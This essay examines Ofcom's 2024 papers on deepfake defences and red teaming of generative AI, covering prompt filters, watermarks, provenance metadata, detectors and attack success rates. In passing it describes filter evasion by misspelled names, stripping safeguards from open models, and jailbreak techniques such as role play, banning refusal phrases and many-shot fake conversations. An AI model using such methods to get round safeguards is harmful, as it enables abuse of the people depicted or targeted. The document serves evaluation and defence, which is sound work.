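# Ofcom's 2024 assessments of deepfake defences and red teaming for generative AI harms

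## What Ofcom published in July 2024 and what it counts as a deepfake

Ofcom is the United Kingdom's independent regulator for telecoms, post, broadcasting and, under the Online Safety Act 2023, a large part of the internet. On 23 July 2024 it published two discussion papers about generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, audio or video in response to a prompt. *Deepfake Defences* (2024) is about what technology firms can do to limit deepfakes. The word dates from 2017, when it meant videos with the faces of female celebrities on the bodies of pornographic actors. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024) is about red teaming, which means attacking a model with tailored prompts to find out whether it will produce harmful content.

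### Whom the Online Safety Act reaches

The Act places duties on two main kinds of service. A user-to-user service, such as a social network, a forum or a dating app, lets people post material that other users can come across. A search service lets people search more than one website or database. Either is a regulated service if it has links with the UK and no exemption applies. Its provider must assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content, act to reduce that risk, and remove such content when it appears. If children are likely to use the service, the provider must also protect them from some legal material, such as posts that encourage self-harm. Ofcom writes Codes of Practice listing measures services can take to comply, and it can fine services that fail in their duties. These duties were not yet in force when the two papers came out. The illegal content duties took effect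 in March 2025 and the age checks for pornography at the end of July 2025 (Woodhouse, 2026, *The Online Safety Act*, House of Commons Library briefing).

The duties fall mostly on "downstream" firms, which put AI models or their outputs in front of users. An "upstream" firm, which builds or hosts a model, mostly falls outside them, because training an image generator is not running a social network or a search engine. The exceptions depend on what a product lets people do. Ofcom explained in its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) that a chatbot is in scope if users can share its output with each other or publish chatbots of their own, if it searches more than one website or database, or if it can generate pornography. A chatbot with none of these features is outside the Act, as Ofcom confirmed in *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025).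 Once a user shares a deepfake on a user-to-user service, the same rules apply to it as to human-made content, wherever it came from.

MPs have been unhappy with this boundary. In July 2025 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the Act "already out of date" on generative AI, as quoted in the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026). The committee's chair later told the Commons that ministers and Ofcom had given conflicting evidence on whether the Act covers the technology at all, according to an exchange reproduced by Westminster Brief. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 now lets ministers extend the illegal content duties to providers of AI services. That extension would come no earlier than 2027, according to the law firm Winston Taylor's *Online Safety Regime Extended By Children's Wellbeing And Schools Act* (2026). In July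 2024 ministers did not have this power, and Ofcom could do little more than encourage most of the companies whose models make deepfakes.

### What the papers rest on, and what standing they have

For the deepfakes paper, Ofcom interviewed experts, reviewed the literature and ran a poll. For the red teaming paper, it interviewed experts, read industry and academic work, talked to firms with experience of red teaming, and took part in real exercises. Ofcom reports no tests of its own on any filter, watermark or detector. Its judgements about whether a defence works are nearly always based on academic studies, news stories or companies' statements about their own products.

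Both papers carry the same notice that they are not formal guidance, do not recommend or require specific actions, and "do not necessarily represent the concluded position of Ofcom". This is slightly at odds with the text, in which Ofcom urges model developers to evaluate their models and to delay a release if they have not dealt with the risks, and offers red teamers ten good practices. It is reasonable to read these as views without legal force. However, Ofcom says in each paper that it might consider putting the measures into a future Code of Practice or guidance.

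### The definition and its hard cases

Ofcom defines a deepfake as audio-visual content, generated or manipulated using AI, that misrepresents someone or something. Each of these three conditions causes some difficulty.

"Audio-visual" covers images, video and sound, but not text. Ofcom does not quite keep to this, since its examples of harm from deepfakes include using generative AI to write scripts for grooming a child. That is a real danger, but it is not a deepfake by Ofcom's own wording.

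The condition about AI excludes a well-known video of the American politician Nancy Pelosi, which someone slowed down at intervals so that she seemed to slur her words. The clip misrepresents her as much as an AI fake could. Ofcom calls it a "cheapfake", meaning deceptive content made by simpler methods, and sets such material aside, though it still asks industry to deal with it. This exclusion makes sense in a paper about AI tools, since a filter inside an image generator can't stop someone from slowing down a video, but it makes less sense as a rule for what a platform should take down. Ofcom itself cites Meta's Oversight Board, which criticised the company's policy on synthetic media for focusing too much on how people had made the content.

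"Misrepresents" is the hardest of the three. A fake picture of a bombed-out battlefield with no people in it qualifies easily, because the definition covers misrepresenting things as well as people. So does an invented newsreader making claims about a Taiwanese election candidate. It is less clear whether a picture misrepresents whenever it shows something that never happened, or only when it leads viewers to believe that it happened.

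The AI image of Pope Francis in a designer-style puffer jacket is a deepfake on the first reading, yet Ofcom lists it as an example of comedy and satire in a box headed "Synthetic content for good". The second reading would exclude satire, at least where everyone gets the joke, but it would also exclude a sexual image of a female politician that no viewer takes for real. Ofcom clearly wants that image to count, and concedes in a footnote that such an image can still damage her reputation, well-being and sexual autonomy. The difference between the two images is harm, which is not part of the definition. Ofcom says only that deepfakes are "usually" intended to cause harm by deceiving people.

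Ofcom uses the term inconsistently elsewhere too. *A deep dive into deepfakes that demean, defraud and disinform* (2024), the announcement that accompanied the papers, describes deepfakes as clips that people make with AI "to look real", which is yet another criterion. It also reports that the type children most often said they had seen was a "funny or satirical deepfake".

The looseness of Ofcom's definition has little legal effect, because a service's duties depend on whether content is illegal or harmful to children, and the word "deepfake" does not settle either question. A political fake that breaks no law and poses no risk to children can meet the definition and still fall outside those duties. The looseness matters more to anyone building a filter or detector. Software may establish that AI made an image, but whether the image misrepresents anyone depends on context, and Ofcom accepts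 that in some cases nobody can tell until the creator shares it.

### Demean, defraud, disinform

Ofcom sorts harmful deepfakes by their core purpose.

| | Demean | Defraud | Disinform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To humiliate, shame or abuse | To gain money or do other harm by deception | To influence opinion or sow distrust |
| Target | A known individual | One or more individuals, often whoever responds | A group, or society as a whole |
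| Audience | Few to many, sometimes only the victim | One person or many | Many |
| Example | A sexual image made without consent | An advert in which a fake Martin Lewis, the consumer finance broadcaster, promotes a non-existent investment | Fake audio of the Slovak politician Michal Šimečka discussing how to rig an election |

The types also differ in how long the harm lasts. Ofcom expects a scam video to have a short "harm half-life" because it either fools its target or does not, though an old one may still deceive new victims. A fake about a candidate has much less effect after polling day, while one that feeds a conspiracy theory can circulate for years. Ofcom describes the emotional and reputational harm to the subject of a sexual deepfake as lifelong, even when the file is no longer accessible online.

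Ofcom calls the scheme "necessarily simplistic" and points to overlaps between its categories. Sexual deepfakes of women journalists demean them and may also discourage critical reporting. In sextortion, an offender makes or threatens to make a fake intimate image and demands money or further sexual material, which Ofcom treats as both demeaning and defrauding. "Defrauding" fits badly, because fraud in Ofcom's scheme works by deceiving somebody, and the victim of this kind of sextortion may know that the image is fake. The threat works because of what other people might think, or simply because the image exists. Proving the image fake would therefore help this victim much less than a similar defence would help someone looking at the false investment advert.

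### How common deepfakes are

In June 2024 Ofcom polled 2,000 people aged 16 and over across the UK and 1,000 children aged 8 to 15 in Great Britain. In the older group, 43% believed they had encountered a deepfake in the previous six months, and 10% thought they had encountered more than ten. Among the children, the figures were 50% and 13%. Only 9% of the older group were confident that they could identify a deepfake, compared with 20% of the children.

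That 9% is a good reason not to read the 43% as a measure of exposure, because people who cannot recognise a deepfake cannot count the ones they have seen. They will miss convincing fakes, and they may mistake genuine clips, cheapfakes and edited photographs for deepfakes. One study that Ofcom cites found people's guesses about fake videos mostly "as good as flipping a coin", and in another, from the University of Waterloo, only 61% could tell AI-generated images of people from real ones. The true figure could be well above or below 43%. News coverage may also have influenced the answers. The poll took place during a general election campaign in which journalists were asking whether deepfakes would sway the result, and 49% of those aged 16 and over who thought they had seen a deepfake said that one involved a politician or political event. Ofcom's announcement nonetheless presented the poll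 as research that "reveals the prevalence of online deepfakes", although it measured how many people think they have seen one.

The finer breakdowns are even less reliable because they are based on so few people. Of the adults who believed they had seen a deepfake, 14% said they had seen a sexual one. Ofcom reports that 17% of these 151 people thought the image showed someone under 18, and 6%, or about nine people, said it showed themselves.

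Ofcom is open about the quality of the other counts it cites. No major platform published figures on deepfakes specifically, so Ofcom relied on surveys and outside organisations, several of which campaign on the issue or sell protection against it. My Image My Choice, a campaign group, counted 276,149 videos on the leading sites for sexual deepfakes in 2023, with more than four billion views. Home Security Heroes, an online security company, reported a 550% rise in deepfake videos between 2019 and 2023 and classed 98% of them as sexual. Onfido, which sells identity checks, reported that attempts to beat its checks with deepfakes rose by 3,000% in a year, but Ofcom repeats this percentage without giving the starting number. These weaknesses don't make the figures false, but most of the figures count files or attempts rather than the people who saw the deepfakes. One exception is a study by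 Fenimore Harper, which found 143 deepfake adverts featuring Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that reached over 400,000 people on Facebook.

Ofcom concludes from this material that non-consensual intimate content seems to be one of the most common forms of deepfake, and that its targets are overwhelmingly women. The claim about women is well supported, but the claim about prevalence depends partly on where people looked. A count on sites devoted to sexual deepfakes will find sexual deepfakes, and no count of online videos will include a cloned voice on a private phone call. Prevalence also doesn't determine how serious a type of deepfake is, since a sexual deepfake can do devastating harm even if only one person sees it.

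There is firmer evidence that deepfakes have become easier to make. Older tools took technical skill, particularly for video, whereas a generative model needs only a typed prompt. One safety technology firm said the price of voice cloning fell from over $10,000 to a few dollars within a year. Reporters found a creator offering a five-minute deepfake video for $65. Ofcom counts over 95 "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. Schoolchildren in the UK, the US and Spain have made such images of one another, and under UK law those images are child sexual abuse material.

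### Stopping creation and setting rules

Ofcom groups possible defences into four routes. Prevention means trying to stop people from creating harmful deepfakes. Embedding means attaching information about a file's origin through watermarks, provenance metadata or labels. Detection means looking for fakes, whether or not they carry such information. Enforcement means setting rules for what users may create and share, and acting against those who break them.

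Developers can start preventing deepfakes before a model exists by removing sexual images or pictures of celebrities from the training data, so that the finished model is worse at producing either. Once the model is running, a prompt filter can refuse a request such as one for a nude version of a photograph. An output filter uses a classifier, a model that sorts content into categories, to inspect the finished image and block it if it looks harmful. Red teaming helps developers decide what to filter. Prevention takes fewer resources than finding a deepfake after it has spread, and Ofcom thinks it is best suited to sexual deepfakes, and to frauds where the user's purpose is obvious from the request.

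The purpose of a request for an image of a politician is seldom obvious. Midjourney and OpenAI are among the developers that have used prompt filters, including to block images of figures such as Joe Biden and Donald Trump, but such blocks stop satirists as well as forgers. Prompt filters can also be evaded. Microsoft's Designer tool had one against images of public figures, and users got round it to make sexual images of Taylor Swift by misspelling her name. A list of banned names catches only the spellings on it, while the model can still match a misspelled name to the person. An output filter avoids the spelling problem but is no better at detecting what the user intends to do with the picture.

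Open models are harder to safeguard because anyone can download and alter their files. Whoever has the files can delete the filters, and can train the model further on material the developer deliberately left out. Ofcom gives two examples, both text models. One is an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama 2. The other, which a researcher trained on posts from the message board 4chan, wrote over 15,000 messages there in a day. Both show how easily people can remove safeguards, though neither produced a deepfake. More directly, Ofcom reports that some apps in the deepfake trade run on open models that their makers have deliberately tuned for harmful content.

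Ofcom does not estimate how many harmful requests filters stop. Its evidence suggests that filters are most useful against casual users, who will try a mainstream tool once or twice and give up. That is a good reason to have filters, since some of these users are schoolchildren, but it is a much weaker one when the same child can find a nudify app through a search engine.

Social media platforms, model developers and model hosts set rules that can apply to deepfakes. In 2024 TikTok required users to disclose realistic synthetic scenes and banned synthetic media showing real private individuals. X banned synthetic or out-of-context media likely to deceive or confuse. Anthropic, a model developer, banned the use of its models for fraud or misinformation, and Hugging Face, which hosts other people's models, banned sharing code that could be used to create harmful content. Penalties range from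 a warning to the loss of an account. OpenAI, for instance, removed a developer who had built a bot impersonating the US presidential candidate Dean Phillips.

Some of these rules are vague, banning "harmful content" without saying what it is. Others have arbitrary limits. Before Meta revised its policy, it covered only videos that made people appear to say things they had not said. Almost every platform policy that Ofcom reviewed also applied only to deliberate deception. Such a policy does not cover a sexual deepfake that nobody believes is real, so the victim is protected only if the platform has a separate rule on nudity or consent that does, as YouTube has. Licences that forbid misuse of open models are nearly unenforceable, because developers can rarely see who is running the model or stop them. It was hard to say in 2024 how often any of these companies enforced their rules, because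 platforms, developers and hosts had disclosed little about it.

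## Watermarks, provenance metadata, labels and detection

Filters and platform rules let some deepfakes through, so Ofcom's other two routes, embedding and detection, deal with files that already exist.

### How each technique works

A watermark sits in the content itself. Software makes tiny changes to an image's pixels in a pattern that depends on a secret key, and a matching detector later checks for that pattern. Google DeepMind's SynthID works this way, and Ofcom reports the company's claim that the mark survives resizing and colour changes. A watermark can also carry a short message, such as which tool made the picture and when. AudioSeal, which watermarks audio, can mark just the parts of a recording that someone has edited with AI.

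Stability AI and other developers of open models include code that watermarks each output, but anyone who downloads such a model can delete that code. Meta has proposed Stable Signature, which moves the watermark into the model. Fritz (2026) describes the method in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content*, a study for the European Commission. Developers retrain the decoder, the part of an image generator that produces the final picture, until every picture contains the same hidden string of bits. This leaves no separate step to delete. Other developers told Ofcom that this can make the images worse, and an attacker who has the right component of the model can still remove the mark.

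Provenance metadata is a record kept with a file. Under the C2PA standard, the software that creates an image records what made it and when. It then computes a hash, a short code derived from the file's contents, and digitally signs the record and the hash. If someone changes the picture or the record, the signature check fails. Editing software that supports the standard adds a new signed layer and keeps the old one, so the record can include the file's whole history.

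A signed C2PA record is hard to forge but easy to remove, since a screenshot is a new file with no record. A valid signature shows who signed the record and that nothing has changed since, but Fritz points out that C2PA does not require anyone to check whether the signed statements were true. He also criticises the specification for accepting expired or revoked certificates.

An AI label is a notice shown to users. A platform can add one automatically when it detects a watermark or metadata, or it can ask the uploader to disclose that the content is AI-generated. YouTube requires creators to disclose realistic synthetic content, and usually puts the notice in the description below the video. For health, news and elections, it puts a more prominent label on the video itself.

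A forensic classifier can work on content that was not marked beforehand. Developers train it on known examples to detect traces of generation, such as mismatched shadows, unnatural blinking or inconsistencies in a sound wave. One tool Ofcom describes measures colour changes in a face to infer blood flow, which should be detectable in a video of a real person.

Hash matching finds only known content, because a platform compares a fingerprint of each upload with a database of existing fingerprints. The "soft" hashes used for matching stay similar when someone resizes or recompresses a picture, unlike C2PA's hash, which is meant to change when anything in the file changes. Shared databases already exist for CSAM, terrorist content and non-consensual intimate images, but they don't include deepfakes that nobody has reported or reviewed.

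### The argument for marking

Ofcom does not set out the argument for watermarks, metadata and labels step by step. Spelled out, it needs five premises:

1. The generator applies the mark.
2. The mark survives editing and attempts to remove it.
3. The platform reads the mark.
4. The viewer understands the resulting label.
5. The harm depends on the viewer being deceived.

The premises must all hold at once, which is demanding. For example, if each of the first four held 80% of the time, independently of the others, a viewer would get a label they understood in only about 41% of cases. Almost all of Ofcom's 2024 objections are to one of the five premises, and there is now better evidence on most of them. Some of it comes from Ofcom's follow-up paper, *Deepfake Defences 2: The Attribution Toolkit* (2025), which covers watermarks, provenance metadata, AI labels and context annotations (explanatory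 notes from users or trusted organisations). Like its predecessor, it is not formal guidance.

Watermarking depends on the generator applying the mark. The makers of nudify apps have no reason to do so, and Ofcom thinks it "extremely unlikely" that they would volunteer. People who alter open models can switch marking off. Better watermarking technology won't solve this, because these people don't want a watermark. Respectable developers may not have been marking everything either. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) called it unclear how widely anyone used these techniques in practice. The EU has since made marking a legal duty for providers of generative systems from 2 August 2026, as Conventus Law's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* explains. That should raise the share of marked content from mainstream tools, but it will do much less about people who run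 altered models at home.

In 2024 Ofcom objected that bad actors will try to remove marks, and that ordinary editing, compression and re-sharing can accidentally damage a watermark. It then carried out three technical evaluations of open-source watermarking tools for the Toolkit. *How can tech firms help users spot deepfakes?* (2025), Ofcom's announcement of the paper, reports that basic edits could often strip the watermarks, which means they can be lost even when nobody is trying to remove them.

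Private systems such as SynthID may do better than open-source tools. Fritz reports Google's own results, which show strong detection after mild processing, but says Google has published too little about how SynthID works on images and video for outsiders to assess it. Overall, he considers current watermarks "moderately robust". They can survive simple changes, but heavy cropping, heavy compression or regenerating the picture with another AI model may defeat them. He finds it hard to conceive of a watermark that would completely resist regeneration.

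Newer designs also have trouble with everyday processing. *LAVA*, a scheme from April 2026, puts linked watermarks in a video's sound and pictures to reveal later tampering. On clean files from two collections of test videos, *LAVA* reports 99.5% and 100% accuracy in telling authentic clips, face swaps, cloned voices and combined fakes apart. After JPEG compression, a routine way of shrinking images, accuracy on the second collection fell to 50%. Identifying the type of tampering is harder than detecting it, so this does not mean that half the watermarks vanished, but it does show that a score on clean files can be a poor guide to performance after routine processing. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), a survey of the field, treats a watermark as valuable only if it comes with measured robustness, known failure modes and tests against removal.

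In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft team (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining a watermark with C2PA metadata. The watermark carries an identifier, and a copy of the signed C2PA record sits in an online store. If a file loses its metadata, a platform can read the identifier from the watermark and fetch the record. An attacker who wants to hide the file's origin then has to defeat the watermark as well. Microsoft co-founded C2PA, so it has an interest in a solution built around that standard, but the reasoning is sound. The design makes it more likely that platforms can trace marked content, though it doesn't help with content that was never marked.

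Ofcom noted that a watermark is useless unless other companies can detect it, and that this takes slow, close coordination. Unlike C2PA metadata, watermarks have no common standard, so a platform may need a separate detector for each developer's scheme. Platforms could read metadata easily, but Fritz says many of them strip it out for privacy or to save space. A C2PA record often exceeds 10 kilobytes, which is sometimes more than the picture itself. The Toolkit calls for more standardisation, and *Deepfakes*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, gives shared watermarking standards as an example of what would make detection easier.

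If only a few companies hold a watermark detector, most people can't check anything, but making it public lets attackers keep testing altered copies until one passes. Young and colleagues therefore want extra safeguards, such as multiple watermarks or unique keys, before any company opens its detector to the public. Some deepfakes never pass through an upload check, so social media platforms have no chance to label them. One of Ofcom's examples is a finance worker who transferred £20m to fraudsters after a live deepfake video call.

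Ofcom's position in 2024 was that nobody really knew whether viewers understand AI labels, and it asked for more research. The Toolkit's survey found that 85% of adults support AI labels on online platforms but only 34% have ever seen one. That gap could mean that platforms rarely apply labels or that people rarely notice them. The 85% support for labels isn't evidence that they work.

Ofcom concluded from its wider evidence that attribution measures can help users think more critically if platforms design and test them carefully. It also wants labels to show how creators used AI, not just whether they did, because much content is partly real and partly synthetic. The label "AI-generated" doesn't distinguish a retouched holiday photo from a fabricated depiction of a war crime. RPC's *UK government publishes research briefing into labelling of GenAI content* summarises a briefing that calls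 such labels "process-based", meaning that they explain how someone made the content without necessarily implying any risk. Viewers would be wrong to read a process-based label as a warning that content is false, or its absence as a guarantee that content is true.

Ofcom had also tested labels in a March 2025 experiment, reported in *Helping Users to Assess Content Online* (2026). In a simulated feed, 6,000 UK adults judged 15 posts, ten of them true and five false. Some participants saw labels on the false posts, some took a short quiz beforehand on spotting false content, and some got both. Labels from fact-checkers improved participants' scores, as did labels reading "AI has flagged this information as fake". Notes from other users had no statistically significant effect on their own. The quiz alone improved scores more than the labels alone, even though the labels marked every false post.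 The most effective combination was the quiz with a reminder and a fact-checker label, which raised the accuracy score on false posts by about 19% compared with no help.

The "AI" in this experiment judged the post rather than creating it, and the labels addressed whether a claim was false, which a watermark can't establish. The experiment therefore wasn't a test of AI labels in the usual sense, but the result does support Ofcom's view that platforms should not leave users to identify deepfakes with only a label to help them.

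Fraud and disinformation mostly do harm by deceiving people, but deepfakes that demean someone often do harm even when viewers know they are fake. Ofcom concedes that proving a sexual deepfake false can leave its harmful impact unchanged. Even if everyone on a platform read and believed a perfect label, the victim's image would still be in circulation.

Marks could still help such victims, even when no viewer is deceived, by prompting a platform to review a file or helping investigators trace the tool that made it. But the generator must have applied a mark, and the apps that specialise in these images are the least likely to do so. The argument is therefore weakest for what Ofcom thinks is one of the most common types of deepfake, and strongest for misleading content that people make with mainstream tools and share without trying to hide its origin.

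### When real footage looks fake

Marking could also cause harm. If people come to expect labels and metadata, they may distrust genuine content that has none. A politician caught on camera could then dismiss the recording as a deepfake, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend.

Ofcom's experiment is somewhat reassuring because none of the interventions significantly reduced participants' accuracy on true posts. But the labelled feeds had labels on every false post and on no true ones. Real feeds contain unlabelled fakes and sometimes mislabelled originals, and the liar's dividend would grow under those conditions.

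Young and colleagues describe a further danger, "reversal" attacks, which make authentic content look synthetic or synthetic content look authentic. An attacker can do this without breaking any cryptography if people misread what the signals mean. The remedies they propose mostly concern how results are displayed. They recommend that public tools show only high-confidence results, or at least keep weaker ones clearly separate, and show where in a picture an edit occurred.

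They also conclude that an ordinary offline camera cannot give its pictures high-confidence provenance, because it lacks the secure hardware needed to sign them. A witness who films an atrocity with such a camera may therefore have no strong way to prove that the footage is genuine, while a picture from a commercial AI service comes with strong provenance data.

### Detection without a mark

Classifiers work without the cooperation of a generator's developer, which is why Ofcom calls detection vital for content from open models. But they depend on flaws that the next generation of tools may not have. One forensic expert told Ofcom that a technique lasts two to five years before it needs replacing. By that estimate, some techniques that were new when the paper came out already need replacing. Editing also makes classifiers less reliable. The human rights group Witness tested a variety of tools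 and found that cropping a file, lowering its resolution or making copies often led to wrong results.

Detector accuracy depends so much on whether the test resembles the training data that no single figure sums up current performance. *FakeMark* (2025) tests whether software can name the system that generated a piece of synthetic speech. Without a watermark, two versions of its detector were right 99% and 100% of the time on a familiar collection of recordings, but 5% and 6% of the time on unfamiliar collections. With the scheme's watermark, one version was right on every clean file in the unfamiliar collections, and on 79% after various distortions. Naming the generator is harder than deciding whether speech is synthetic, so these figures don't show how accurate a simple deepfake detector would be. But the drop fits Fritz's account of image and video detectors, which can do very well in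 controlled tests and much worse when the generation method changes or someone is trying to fool them.

Platforms cannot rely on people to spot or report the deepfakes that other defences miss. In a 2026 test by the consumer group Which?, even experts at Kingston University failed to identify every video correctly, according to Newswav's *Warning issued over deepfake ads*. Ofcom cites its earlier research that 60% of online users encounter harmful content and only 20% of those would report it.

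Even an accurate classifier can produce many false alarms when its target is rare. In 2024 OpenAI said that its classifier for DALL-E 3, its image generator at the time, caught 98% of DALL-E 3 images and wrongly flagged 0.5% of non-AI images. If, for example, a platform ran it on a million images, with 1% from DALL-E 3 and the rest not AI-generated, those rates would produce 9,800 correct flags and 4,950 false ones.

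| | 1% from DALL-E 3 | 0.1% from DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 images | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct flags (98%) | 9,800 | 980 |
| Other images | 990,000 | 999,000 |
| Wrong flags (0.5%) | 4,950 | 4,995 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 66% | about 16% |

The classifier performs equally well in both columns, which differ in how many DALL-E 3 images there are to find. If the platform labelled every flagged image automatically, it would label almost 5,000 genuine pictures as fake in either case, adding to the liar's dividend by making real images easier to dismiss. Sending flagged images to human reviewers would avoid much of that, but they would have to check up to 14,750 pictures per million. The example also makes the classifier look better than it would in practice, because it leaves out the compression and cropping that images go through online, and fakes from every other generator.

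Reviewers would also have to judge whether each synthetic image misrepresents anyone, and Ofcom says that often only humans can do this. The need for human review makes detection expensive. Ofcom worries that smaller platforms won't be able to afford it, and that larger ones will concentrate on fakes of public figures and neglect those of ordinary people.

Hash matching reduces reviewers' work because they can assess an image once and the platform can then find its copies automatically. Its typical error is a collision, where two different files produce the same hash. Ofcom is particularly concerned about deepfakes made by altering a picture already in a database, because the original and the fake may be similar enough to match. It also warns that slight alterations can change a file's hash without changing how the image looks. Ofcom classes this as a collision too, but it is the opposite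 error, because the system fails to match a copy.

Young and colleagues rule out soft hashes as high-confidence proof of origin and point to the cost of running them at scale. But a victim of a sexual deepfake doesn't need proof of origin. A hash match works whether or not AI made the image or anyone believes it is real, and it doesn't need the cooperation of the app that produced it. However, someone must first find and report the image, and other people may already have seen it by then.

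## Red teaming generative AI models

Detection and marking deal with harmful content that already exists, whereas red teamers attack the model itself, ideally while the company can still address what they find. They record which prompts produce harmful content and report the results to the people who control the model, its filters and its launch date, who must act on them for the testing to protect anyone.

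### How it differs from other tests

The closest alternative to red teaming is a benchmark test, which puts the same fixed list of prompts to every model and usually scores the answers automatically. Anyone can then rank the models by score. A red team instead writes prompts for one model and one purpose, and changes them during the test. Ofcom's main example of a benchmark is AI Safety, a trial version that the industry and research group MLCommons released in April 2024. It had more than 43,000 prompts, covered only text, and used Meta's Llama Guard classifier to judge answers in 13 categories of harm, including hate, self-harm and violent crime.

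Ofcom also describes some simpler methods. In an A/B test, people see answers from two models and choose the one that better meets some criterion, such as harmlessness. This shows which model is better but not whether either is good enough. User reports come from real use, but only after someone has seen the harmful content, and few people who see it report it. A spot check involves reviewing a random sample of a live model's responses for harmful ones. Ofcom calls this one of the simplest but least rigorous methods. That seems a little unfair, since a spot check samples what users receive, which neither a benchmark nor a red team does. But a service would need very large samples to catch rare harms.

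Ofcom sees flexibility and adaptability as the main advantages of red teaming. One person can test for a handful of harms, or a large team can work through a full list. If fraudsters invent a new scam or self-harm communities change their slang, testers can write new prompts, while a benchmark's list is harder to update. However, the results of different exercises cannot be compared. If one team gets harmful output from 5% of its prompts and another gets it from 2%, the second model may be safer, or the second team may have used easier prompts. Ofcom says that even two exercises within the same company cannot be compared.

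A company can reduce that last problem by rerunning some of its old prompts on each new version of a model, as a small private benchmark, while also adding new ones. Ofcom's claim that small firms can afford a useful exercise also needs qualifying. One successful prompt is enough to find a failure, so even a single tester may learn something definite in an afternoon, but the firm learns very little if that tester finds nothing.

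### Ofcom's worked example

Ofcom divides red teaming into four stages (planning, attacking, analysing and acting) and illustrates them with a hypothetical case. A large social media service, used mostly by children, is considering adding a chatbot that produces text and images. The service wants to know whether the chatbot will produce eating disorder content.

Much of the planning is deciding what would count as a failure. The service brings in an outside specialist in eating disorders and child safety, agrees on a definition with examples of what does and doesn't meet it, and asks the model's developer what weaknesses earlier tests found. The team then invents some users. One is a child who looks at posts about fitness, food and celebrities, and might come across harmful material by accident. The team uses this persona to test whether the chatbot produces harmful content for someone who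 hasn't asked for it. Another persona already has an eating disorder and goes looking for such content, which tests whether the chatbot's safeguards hold when a user asks for it.

To attack the chatbot, the team writes prompts by hand and then has a language model produce variations until there are 10,000. Ofcom cites research by Perez and colleagues which found that prompts written by language models compared well with human ones for diversity and complexity. Collecting prompts written by hand is slow, and Anthropic took eight months to gather nearly 40,000 from 324 paid crowdworkers. But people with the right knowledge can write prompts that a model would probably not produce by varying old ones. ActiveFence, a safety technology firm, had specialists and native speakers produce over 20,000 prompts across seven languages, including requests for hate speech in Bengali that used the phrases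 of a local nationalist movement.

The attacks fall into a few broad types. A tester may ask the model to play a character, tell it to begin by agreeing, forbid it from using phrases that refuse, hide a request in irrelevant text, or interrupt one task to start another. Models that seem to withstand these separately often fail against a combination. New types also appear as models change. Once models could read very long prompts, Anthropic found that an attacker could fill one with invented conversations in which an assistant answers harmful questions. With enough of these conversations, the model became more likely to answer a real harmful question.

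Classifiers then sort the chatbot's responses. In Ofcom's hypothetical example, the chatbot is weaker on images than on text, and particularly weak against role play. The service adds prompt filters aimed at role play and stronger output filters for images. It sends a report to the developer and to groups that support people with eating disorders, and delays the launch until the new measures are in place.

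The story ends without anyone attacking the chatbot again to see whether the new filters work, although Ofcom advises elsewhere in the paper that firms test before and after adding safeguards. The service also never decides what failure rate it would accept.

Ofcom estimates that the exercise would take 12 people a total of 143 person-days: 43 for planning, 55 for running the attacks, 30 for analysis and 15 for the report. The estimate excludes computing costs, which Ofcom expects to be low for most services, and the cost of fixing whatever the team finds. It is for a first attempt, so later rounds should be cheaper. However, it covers only one harm on one chatbot.

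Ofcom asked readers whether this figure resembles real exercises, and its paper allows a rough check. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI had 50 outside experts test it for 10 to 40 hours each, reportedly at about $100 an hour. That makes 500 to 2,000 hours, or roughly 60 to 250 eight-hour days, and $50,000 to $200,000 in fees. Ofcom's 143 days falls within this range, but OpenAI's figure excludes its own staff, and the experts were testing a whole general-purpose model. Meta used 350 people to test Llama 2, including an internal team of about 20.

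### What an attack success rate measures

The usual summary of a red teaming exercise is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack prompts that produce the specified harm. If 300 of the 10,000 prompts in Ofcom's example had succeeded, the ASR would be 3%. The breakdown below uses invented numbers to illustrate how much that average could hide.

| Type of prompt | Prompts | Successes | ASR |
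|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| All others | 9,000 | 100 | 1.1% |
| Total | 10,000 | 300 | 3% |

The 3% average greatly understates how often a user who has discovered role play would succeed. Users can also try again. If each role-play attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would work about 67% of the time. The average also depends on how many easy prompts the team includes. Adding another 10,000 prompts that the model always refuses would halve the ASR to 1.5% without making the chatbot any safer. Ofcom suggests breaking the rate down by type of attack and type of content, which would reveal the higher success rate of role play but wouldn't account for repeated attempts or the number of easy prompts.

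A low ASR does not put an upper limit on the danger. If a tester drew 10,000 prompts at random from real use and none of them produced harm, the tester could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.03%. Red teamers can't make this calculation because they write prompts they think might work, and their results don't cover attacks that didn't occur to them. Real attackers will also drop the methods that fail and share the ones that succeed, so they may do much better than the red team did. For ordinary users, the ASR usually overstates the risk, because most of them aren't attacking the model at all. An ASR of 3% therefore doesn't mean that 3% of conversations, or at most 3%, will go wrong.

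ActiveFence has scored responses on a five-point scale that separates clear refusals from answers that are irrelevant or show that the model did not recognise the prompt. A simple count of safe and unsafe answers would treat all of these as safe. The distinction matters because a model that gives a nonsensical reply has failed to detect a dangerous request, and a more capable version might comply.

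### Where red teaming falls short

Any mistake in judging the outputs changes the ASR. One of Ofcom's interviewees said reviewers often reach a "saturation point" after 20 hours. At one minute per response, a single reviewer would need about 167 hours to judge 10,000 responses, so the fictional team has good reason to use classifiers.

Classifiers also make mistakes. One developer's classifiers mistook pictures of belly buttons for sexual content, and earlier Ofcom research found that a popular hate speech tool misidentified 87% of the real hate speech in a test set. A classifier that missed harmful responses at that rate would find only 39 of the 300 in the illustration above, giving an apparent ASR of about 0.4%. OpenAI's research found that automated labelling was comparable to labelling by lightly trained moderators, but that well-trained moderators did better than both. A red team can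 estimate how many harmful responses its classifier misses by having specialists check a random sample of those labelled safe.

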